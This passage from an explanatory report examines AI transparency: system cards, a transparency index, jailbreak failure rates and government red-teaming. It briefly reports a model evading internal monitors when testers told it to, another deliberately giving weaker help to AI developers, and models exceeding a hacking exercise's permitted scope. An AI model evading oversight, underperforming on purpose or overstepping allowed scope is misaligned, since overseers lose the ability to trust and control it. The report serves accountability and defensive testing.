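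A system card may not cover every model in a product range. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one attempt to compare companies' practices by scoring how much they disclose.

Readers can sometimes see how a rating relates to safeguards even when the rating is hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first Critical rating for cybersecurity. The rating meant that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and monitored its work inside the company. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. Readers can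 see that these measures address theft and malicious use, but have to trust OpenAI to flag the right users.

### Standards for reporting

Several groups have proposed standards that would make these reports easier to check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They want each report to explain what each test measures, how the company ran it and how the results affected its decisions, and they supply a three-page template. Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2 concerns how the results affected Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic had said in advance which results would put a model at CB-2, readers could have judged that decision for themselves.

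STREAM covers what a company writes about a test, while the AEF-1 standard is for outside evaluators, whose independence and access also affect how much readers can rely on the result. SecureBio checked its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1. It disclosed when it received each version of the model. It also disclosed that OpenAI had suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities but left the choice of methods to SecureBio.

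Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a card that a company would keep updating after a model's release. Software makers already assign standard identification numbers to publicly known security flaws, so customers can check whether a product has a particular flaw and whether the maker has fixed it. The researchers would extend this to AI safety hazards and make the records readable by software. A bank that had built a customer service system on another company's model could then learn that the developer had fixed a jailbreak, without searching a new 200-page report.

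Outsiders can also review the cards without testing the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a review can catch a missing explanation, but not a test that a company ran and never mentioned.

### The objection that companies choose what to publish

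Critics object that a company decides which tests to run, on which version of the model, and which results to publish. Wildeford complains that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". Transformer also quotes an analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its biology tests on o1-preview, an earlier model. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

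Companies also change or drop tests between reports. Anthropic is retiring its DNA-screening test, and OpenAI dropped two tests of whether hidden instructions in documents or websites can hijack a model, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Both decisions have good technical reasons, but such changes make it harder for readers to follow a risk from one model to the next, and a company that wanted to hide a bad trend could give the same reasons.

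System cards include some unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. These disclosures are some evidence that companies don't publish only good news, but readers still can't know what they left out.

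Defenders of publication reply that outsiders can at least contest a claim once it is published. In its June card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately less effective help to people developing advanced language models. Willison drew attention to the passage the next day, through a post by Jonathon Ready headed "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, records that Anthropic reversed the hidden restriction within 48 hours, and Anthropic noted the change in the card's changelog on 11 June. A few readers of a very long document had changed the company's policy, but they were objecting to a restriction, so the case does not show that public pressure produces stronger safeguards against misuse.

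Outsiders can also use a company's published threshold to challenge its conclusions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had argued that AI was not yet causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research either, Mowshowitz objected, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Critics could challenge a biology rating in the same way if its threshold were equally clear.

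Publication also leaves a record of corrections. Within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It had also corrected scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding a misconfiguration. A clinic might have relied on the original scores, so the correction could help prevent misapplication, but only if the clinic looked at the card again.

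The law determines whether anyone can enforce a published claim. Google's promise to the White House was voluntary, so the company faced criticism but no penalty under that promise when Gemini 2.5 Pro's report was late. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, which gives regulators there legal grounds to act when a company's report is missing or false.

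## Scoring companies on transparency

System cards vary so much that readers can't easily tell which companies disclose the most. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to help by giving each company a score out of 100. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can build into many products. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions of the index since 2023. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also the first author of the California report that expressed hope for a "race to the top", and the index is a practical attempt to start one. Journalists and lawmakers can use it to see which companies score lowest without reading the system cards.

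The index could reduce misuse only indirectly. A company with a poor score would have to respond by disclosing more about its safeguards or the abuse it catches, and someone would then have to use that information to make misuse harder.

### How the scoring works

The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. As Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explain, each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators follow a model from its raw materials to its users:

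| Domain | Indicators in 2025 | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, labour, computing power, energy, cost |
| Model | 30 | The model's properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release |
| Downstream | 36 | Who uses the model, usage policies, incidents, accountability |

Yes-or-no scoring can be harsh. One indicator covers a model's basic properties, including its size, its architecture and the types of input it accepts. A company that withholds any of these, such as the size, gets no credit for disclosing the rest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official summary of the results, lists six companies, including Google and OpenAI, that scored zero on every indicator about basic model information.

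The researchers have changed how they collect information with each edition. In 2023 they searched for what ten companies had already made public, scored it, and let each company dispute its scores before publication. In 2024 they asked companies to submit their own reports, which could include information that had not been public, and fourteen did. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports. They compiled reports for six more, including Anthropic and xAI. An AI agent helped find documents for these, and people checked what it found.

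### The indicators that bear on misuse

One downstream indicator covers how a company enforces its acceptable use policy, the rules on what people may do with a model, and another covers how often it enforces them. Scoring these separately makes sense because a company can describe its system of warnings and bans without revealing whether it has ever banned anyone. A third indicator covers whether the company discloses incidents of misuse.

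An indicator in the model domain covers whether the company has measured how well its safeguards work and disclosed the result. The definition doesn't require a good result, so a company could earn the point by publishing a test that showed its safeguards often failed. Without a published test, even a company with excellent safeguards could not earn it. That is reasonable in an index of disclosure, but it means a high score doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to misuse.

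One indicator gives a company a point for making its model open-weight. Open weights let outsiders study the model closely but also remove its safeguards, which may make malicious use easier.

The 2025 edition is also less useful for telling malicious use from misapplication. Earlier editions had separate groups of indicators for risks and for limitations, and the risk indicators distinguished unintentional harms, such as bias, from malicious ones, such as disinformation. Wan and colleagues merged all of these into a single group. A company's point for evaluating risks no longer shows whether the company tested for malicious use, misapplication or both.

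Many of the other indicators cover topics that have little to do with misuse of either kind, such as water use, carbon emissions and how the developer organises its staff. Two companies with the same total score could therefore differ greatly in what they disclose about misuse.

### Three years of scores

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
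| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. IBM and two smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36.

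Wan and colleagues describe the fall from 58 to 41 as a reversal of earlier progress, but part of it comes from a harder test. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the list and made several indicators stricter, so that a disclosure had to be useful to count. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports against the new list, so we don't know how much of the fall this explains.

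The mix of companies also changed. Four companies were new in 2025, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions from training its model, but in 2025 it did not. These figures matter to people who study AI's environmental impact, but they would do little to prevent misuse.

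The harder test also can't explain why some companies' scores rose and others fell. IBM and Writer improved significantly, while OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for some of its loss. Meta submitted one in both years and still lost half its score.

### Whether scoring prompts disclosure

The best evidence that the index changes what companies disclose comes from 2024. Companies that submitted reports that year disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. Some set up internal processes for preparing the reports.

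Much of the new information concerned labour and computing power, but several companies also clarified how their usage policies work and how they enforce them. Customers may learn from these disclosures that a planned use is forbidden, and fraudsters may learn roughly what gets an account banned, though the companies presumably considered that risk when choosing what to reveal.

Some of the information might have come out without the index, since lawmakers and journalists were also asking for more openness in those months. Still, the companies put it in reports that the researchers had requested, in a format designed for the index, so the request probably brought at least some of it out sooner. The index was not designed to determine whether a company changed how it enforced its policy or only described what it already did.

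The effect also seems to have weakened. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only 30% did.

Five of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an outstanding one. If so, the index can discourage low scores but will do little to encourage high ones. xAI and Midjourney were at the bottom in 2025, though that was the first year the index included either company.

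Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, perhaps because a large customer can insist on documents before it signs a contract. That pressure probably does more to prevent misapplication than malicious use. A bank choosing a model has good reason to ask what the model does badly, but less reason to ask how often the supplier catches strangers using it for fraud.

A company's score also reflects how much effort it puts into the exercise. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to update them. A company that ignores the request for a report may score lower because it discloses less, or because the researchers missed information it had published.

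The index also leaves out private disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The Partnership considers this a poor substitute for telling the public, but it is sometimes the better way to prevent malicious use. For example, SecureBio privately told OpenAI about the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI closed it before launch. An index of public information would give OpenAI no credit for this unless somebody published an account of it.

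### Gray Swan's tests of safeguards

If transparency limits malicious use, companies that disclose more might be expected to have models that are harder to misuse. Comparing the index with independent tests of safeguards is a first, very rough way to check.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, publishes test results for individual models. Two of its 17 benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards hold when testers seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run both on 54 models and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. The failure rate is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, so lower is better. The newest results, from 17 and 18 November, cover two companies that are also in the index:

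| Company | Position in the 2025 index | Model Gray Swan tested | Chemical failure rate | Biological failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Middle group, above OpenAI | Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI | Middle group, below Google | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI | Middle group, below Google | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Google scored higher on transparency, yet its model's safeguards failed about two to four times as often as those of OpenAI's models.

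All of these rates may look low, but an attacker can try more than once. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 24 attempts at the biological test, this gives about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 78% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker may learn from each failure, which raises the chance, or keep repeating an approach that never works, which lowers it. A company may also notice the attempts and ban the account. The calculation still shows why a difference of three percentage points can matter.

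Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, where people win prizes for getting past the safeguards of unnamed models. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute that tested 22 models working as agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

In a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, participants got past AI models' safeguards in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, but they averaged about 133 successes each. Safeguards that stop most people may therefore be much less effective against a skilled minority, who could also share what they find.

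Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A company that depends on developers' business might hesitate to embarrass them. However, Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks and still published results that ranked Nvidia's Nemotron last. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so OpenAI's good results are more credible where a different tester agrees.

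### Whether transparent companies have stronger safeguards

A different tester did reach a similar result a few months earlier. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests from July in which the non-profit estimated the cost of reliably getting past four models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for less than $300.

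On the 2025 index, Anthropic scored highest of these four companies, followed by Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's model held up and xAI's failed, as would be expected if more transparent companies had safer models. But OpenAI's model did better than Google's, despite OpenAI's lower transparency score.

xAI had one of the two lowest transparency scores, and people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, but the company still produced a model with strong safeguards in at least one area. xAI reports that a later model, Grok 4.6, did better than any other in a test of refusing hazardous biology tasks, including disguised ones. It was also the only model to score above 50% both on refusing those tasks and on completing routine biological work. LatchBio, the biology software company that designed the test, confirms that Grok's new safeguards did not make it wrongly refuse harmless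 tasks. These findings don't contradict FAR.AI's result, which came from an older model and a different test.

The comparison can't show whether transparency improves or weakens safeguards. It covers only four companies, two of which have similar scores. The scored models are also older than those in the safeguard tests. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists them as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and Grok 3. A company's size or safety spending could also affect both its disclosures and its safeguards.

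A model that refused every request would score perfectly on failure rate but be useless to an honest biologist. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that deals with this by measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Safeguards can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts, which range from harmless to catastrophic. From early October to early November 2026, most models' results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A single failure rate or a company's yearly transparency score can be out of date within weeks.

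A better comparison would use only the indicators that concern misuse and score each company in the same month its models were tested. It would also follow the companies over several years to see whether safeguards improve more at those that start disclosing how often their safeguards fail.

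## Testing by outsiders

System cards and transparency scores depend mostly on what a company chooses to publish. Outsiders can learn more by examining a model themselves, and they can report weaknesses for the company to fix. Much of this disclosure is private. The company shows a few testers how its safeguards work, and the testers tell the company how they got past them. This does little for an honest user who has picked the wrong tool, but it can make malicious use harder even if the public never hears about it.

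### Who tests, and what access they need

| Form of scrutiny | Who does it | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Government specialists | The unreleased model, often with safeguards removed, and details of how the safeguards work |
| Bug bounty | Members of the public or invited experts, for prize money | The product or a test version, and permission to attack it |
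| Independent research | Academics, journalists, non-profits | Often just an ordinary account, with some assurance that the company won't ban or sue them |
| Audit | An outside firm or institute | Internal records and staff, as well as the model |

Outside testers can search for gaps in a model's filters much faster if they can see why a request was blocked, since an ordinary account shows only an answer or a refusal. If they also have a version of the model that refuses nothing, they can check whether an attack that gets past the filter would produce anything dangerous. Criminals rarely have this access, so they might take much longer to find a weakness that testers find in a day.

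Some outsiders assess a model's safety testing without using the model themselves. OpenAI has asked assessors to review the methods and evidence behind its own tests, and hopes to do so more often where outsiders could not practically run the tests. Such a review can catch a badly designed test, but the assessors must rely on the company's results.

### Government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023, Britain founded a government institute for AI testing, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024, and NIST announced that the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. A year later, the companies described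 what the testers had found.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then worked out an attack that bypassed those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

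AISI concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, its staff searched for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Whenever OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, AISI attacked it again, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so the testers could continue testing.

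Both institutes also attacked the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards. Blocking that one attack would have been quicker, but similar attacks might still have worked.

| Testers and company | Access | Weaknesses reported | Repairs |
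|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, OpenAI | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, then the released product | Two | Both fixed within one business day |
| AISI, OpenAI | Unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal rules on biology, the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring programs | More than a dozen | Several kinds of repair, but no total published |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic | Models with every level of protection from none to full, design documents, known weaknesses, live classifier scores | Five examples, but no total published | One group patched; three led to other improvements; work continued on the fifth |

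These cases are good evidence that private disclosure can lead to repairs, but they are less useful for estimating how often it does, because the companies published the details and chose what to include. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' websites for the findings, as does NIST. In a later review of its year, AISI reported "dozens of vulnerabilities" from its biology work with the two companies, without giving separate figures for each company.

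OpenAI also reported that, in AISI's opinion, OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the testing, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. AISI could keep trying only because OpenAI had turned off the bans.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours. But AISI had by then studied more than 30 advanced systems, and it had found weaknesses in every one whose safeguards it tested.

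### Safeguards that still failed in 2026

OpenAI tested its safeguards unusually hard before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI added protections. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before launch.

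AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less capable, but these appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and counter each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Later that month, in the tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. AISI may have done better because it could read the monitoring program's reasoning and OpenAI's exact rules. OpenAI may also have used AISI's findings to fix the easiest weaknesses by then. Either way, a model can resist a capable outsider and still fail against one who knows how its safeguards work.

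OpenAI responded by changing how it trained the next model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also cites external testing as evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak, but does not give the external testers' results separately.

### Access, time and secrecy

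Government testers depend on companies for nearly everything that lets them test better than an ordinary user could. Their agreements with the companies are voluntary, and AISI acknowledges that it benefited from tools and details that OpenAI and Anthropic keep from the public. A company that disliked a result could give the testers less access next time. However, OpenAI published AISI's finding that the GPT-5.6 safeguards failed in every round, which suggests that AISI did not soften its report to keep its access.

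A government can restrict access too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The companies released those models on 22 September 2026. If the report is right, AISI had no chance to find weaknesses in them before release, although it had usually tested earlier models by that point. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model from an American company.

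OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, which would make the centre's independence more important. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises a concern about political pressure, though it isn't evidence that anyone changed a test result.

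Testers may also have too little time before a launch. The private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI dated its system card 9 July, 36 days later. AISI found some jailbreaks within hours but expected to find more, so the launch came before testers had found all the weaknesses they could. Both companies say longer collaborations uncover more than a single test before release. Testing is still useful after launch, as long as the developer can still repair the safeguards.

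Results often stay private. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some covered unreleased models, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. AISI publishes more, and its blog includes evaluations of the hacking abilities of named models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

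Even the rules for testing can be secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for these tests. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group.

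It is sensible to keep a working attack secret, at least until the company has fixed the weakness. It is harder to justify withholding how many weaknesses testers found, how many the company fixed or how long the test lasted, since these figures wouldn't help an attacker much. Without them, the public can't tell whether a company acts on most reports or only on the ones it later describes.

Testing dangerous versions of a model is itself risky. In August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise in 19 cases, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

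### Bug bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, and AI companies now do the same for jailbreaks. Anthropic considers these bounties and expert teams complementary because bounties bring in many reports from people with different skills, while expert teams look for complicated attacks that take longer to develop.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes how Anthropic had outsiders test an early version of its classifiers. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. Nobody found one, but that version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

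In February 2025 Anthropic opened a test of a more usable version to the public for about a week. The test had eight levels, each with a forbidden question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000. CAISI and AISI later found several universal jailbreaks in the same family of classifiers. The versions differed, but the results fit the companies' view that deep access helps testers find flaws that public testers might miss.

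The company usually decides which flaws it will pay for and what participants may say about them. For a 2025 bounty on its biology safeguards, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak but required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement keeps dangerous methods away from attackers, but it also lets the company decide whether anyone else learns that its safeguards failed.

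### Naming companies in public

The best early measurement of what publicly naming companies can achieve comes from face-analysis software. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that classify people in photographs as men or women. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They needed no special access because the companies sold the service to the public.

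All three programs were wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but more than 20% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company its results and then published them with the companies' names.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the following year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not tested, Amazon and Kairos.

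| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

Error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points at the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named. In August 2018 all three had lower error rates than two companies it had not named, for darker-skinned women and across all photographs.

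Nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether they had improved as well. Raji and Buolamwini therefore could not subtract one group's change from the other's, the way Liang and colleagues did in their trial of model cards. The named companies might also have improved without the criticism, or adjusted their software to suit a test they now knew about. Still, all three improved greatly on the problem the researchers had publicised, so naming them probably contributed.

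The second test also helped check a company's own figures. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. The two tests counted errors differently, which a customer reading only IBM's figure would not have known.

*Actionable Auditing* measured biased errors, not malicious use. An organisation that used one of the improved programs in good faith would have misclassified fewer people, but nothing in the results suggests that the programs became harder to abuse. Someone who wanted to use face analysis to target people for harm might have preferred a more accurate program.

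Naming a company publicly is also safer when the flaw in its product is bias. Knowing that a face-analysis program makes more mistakes about darker-skinned women does not help anyone attack it, whereas a published jailbreak is ready to use. Researchers who want to put similar pressure on AI companies over malicious use have to publish the result without the method, as Gray Swan does with its failure rates.

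### Protecting researchers and sharing what they find

Independent researchers who test AI models for misuse often have to behave like malicious users. They ask for forbidden help and try to get past refusals, which usually breaks a company's terms of service. The company may suspend their accounts, and some researchers fear being sued. OpenAI turned off account bans for AISI, but an academic with an ordinary account has no such arrangement.

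In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked leading developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would be a promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers doing such work from losing their accounts.

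A criminal can claim to be a researcher. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent organisations, such as universities, vet researchers in advance. Alternatively, a company could suspend an account but offer a fair appeal, in which the researcher could show that the work was genuine. The legal protection would depend on how people behaved, so someone who used a jailbreak to do harm would not qualify.

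Some companies already offered researchers special access. Longpre and colleagues considered this inadequate because the programmes were small and poorly funded, and the companies still chose who could take part. A company might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. The safe harbour would let researchers choose what to study, but it would not give them the internal information that made AISI's testing so effective.

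A researcher who finds a flaw has to tell the right people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a shared system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard report to explain which AI system has the flaw, how to reproduce it and whom it could affect. Developers would protect the people who send reports and accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including harmful behaviour that a traditional security team might reject as outside its remit.

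The last part of the proposal was a central service to pass each report to everyone who needs it. A single jailbreak may affect several developers and the businesses that build products on their models, and a researcher may now have to find a contact at each of them. A central service could warn them all, ideally before the details become public. But it would hold a collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security and careful rules about who receives each report.

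OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks, and that it had a team available at all hours to respond to new ones. A common rating would help companies decide which reports to deal with first, but it would be less help to a researcher whose report concerns a company outside the arrangement.

### Proposals for independent auditing

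Testers can show that a safeguard fails, but they usually can't tell whether the company left an unfavourable result out of its system card or ignored an earlier warning. An auditor could check by reading internal records and interviewing staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, wrote it with a new group of colleagues. It calls for outside experts to verify what leading developers claim about safety and security, and to judge their practices against recognised standards.

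The plan covers the whole company, including models that only its staff can use. Brundage and his colleagues define four levels of assurance, because a brief look at one model should not give people as much confidence as a long investigation. At the lowest level, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, they monitor the company continuously and could detect deliberate deception. The group considers the lowest level a reasonable starting point, partly because some of the methods needed for the highest do not exist yet.

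The Federation of American Scientists made a related case that October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, arguing against relying on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence should be available. Auditors would also need agreed standards to measure companies against. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes one attempt, the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical specifications for assessing AI systems. OpenAI helped found Appia, so companies may have considerable influence over the tests they will later have to pass.

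An auditor also has a reason to avoid offending a developer that chooses and pays it. A regulator could appoint the auditor or set rules on independence, and a Californian proposal would go further by placing auditors inside companies. None of these arrangements yet has evidence comparable to the before-and-after results in *Actionable Auditing*.

An auditor could also answer questions that the government tests left open. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could count how many of AISI's reports from 2025 led to a fix and publish only that number.

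## Grok's sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X replied to strangers' photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and xAI's chatbot, Grok, publicly posted the altered pictures. Most of the people in the pictures were women, and some were children. This malicious use took no technical skill. Outsiders usually need a company's cooperation to find out how people misuse its model, and researchers can rarely count the cases. Here, anyone with an X account could see Grok's replies, so several groups could count them.

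### What X and xAI had published

In August 2025, xAI, which also owned X, introduced a "spicy mode" that could generate adult content. Late that year, X built Grok's image editor into the social network. Users could then alter a picture from someone else's post and share the result on the same site, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

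The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, so X's annual risk report was the obvious place for a public warning. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item".

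According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), X acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk in its 2025 report but did not name Grok. One safeguard X listed compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This catches copies of pictures that someone has already reported, so it could do little about one that Grok had just made.

xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. By signing, it committed to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images made without consent. Its terms of service made users responsible for what they produced. It had also just tied for last place in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. From X's reports, the code and the terms, a reader could tell that the companies knew about this kind of abuse, but not how often the image editor would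 refuse to undress someone.

### How the abuse spread

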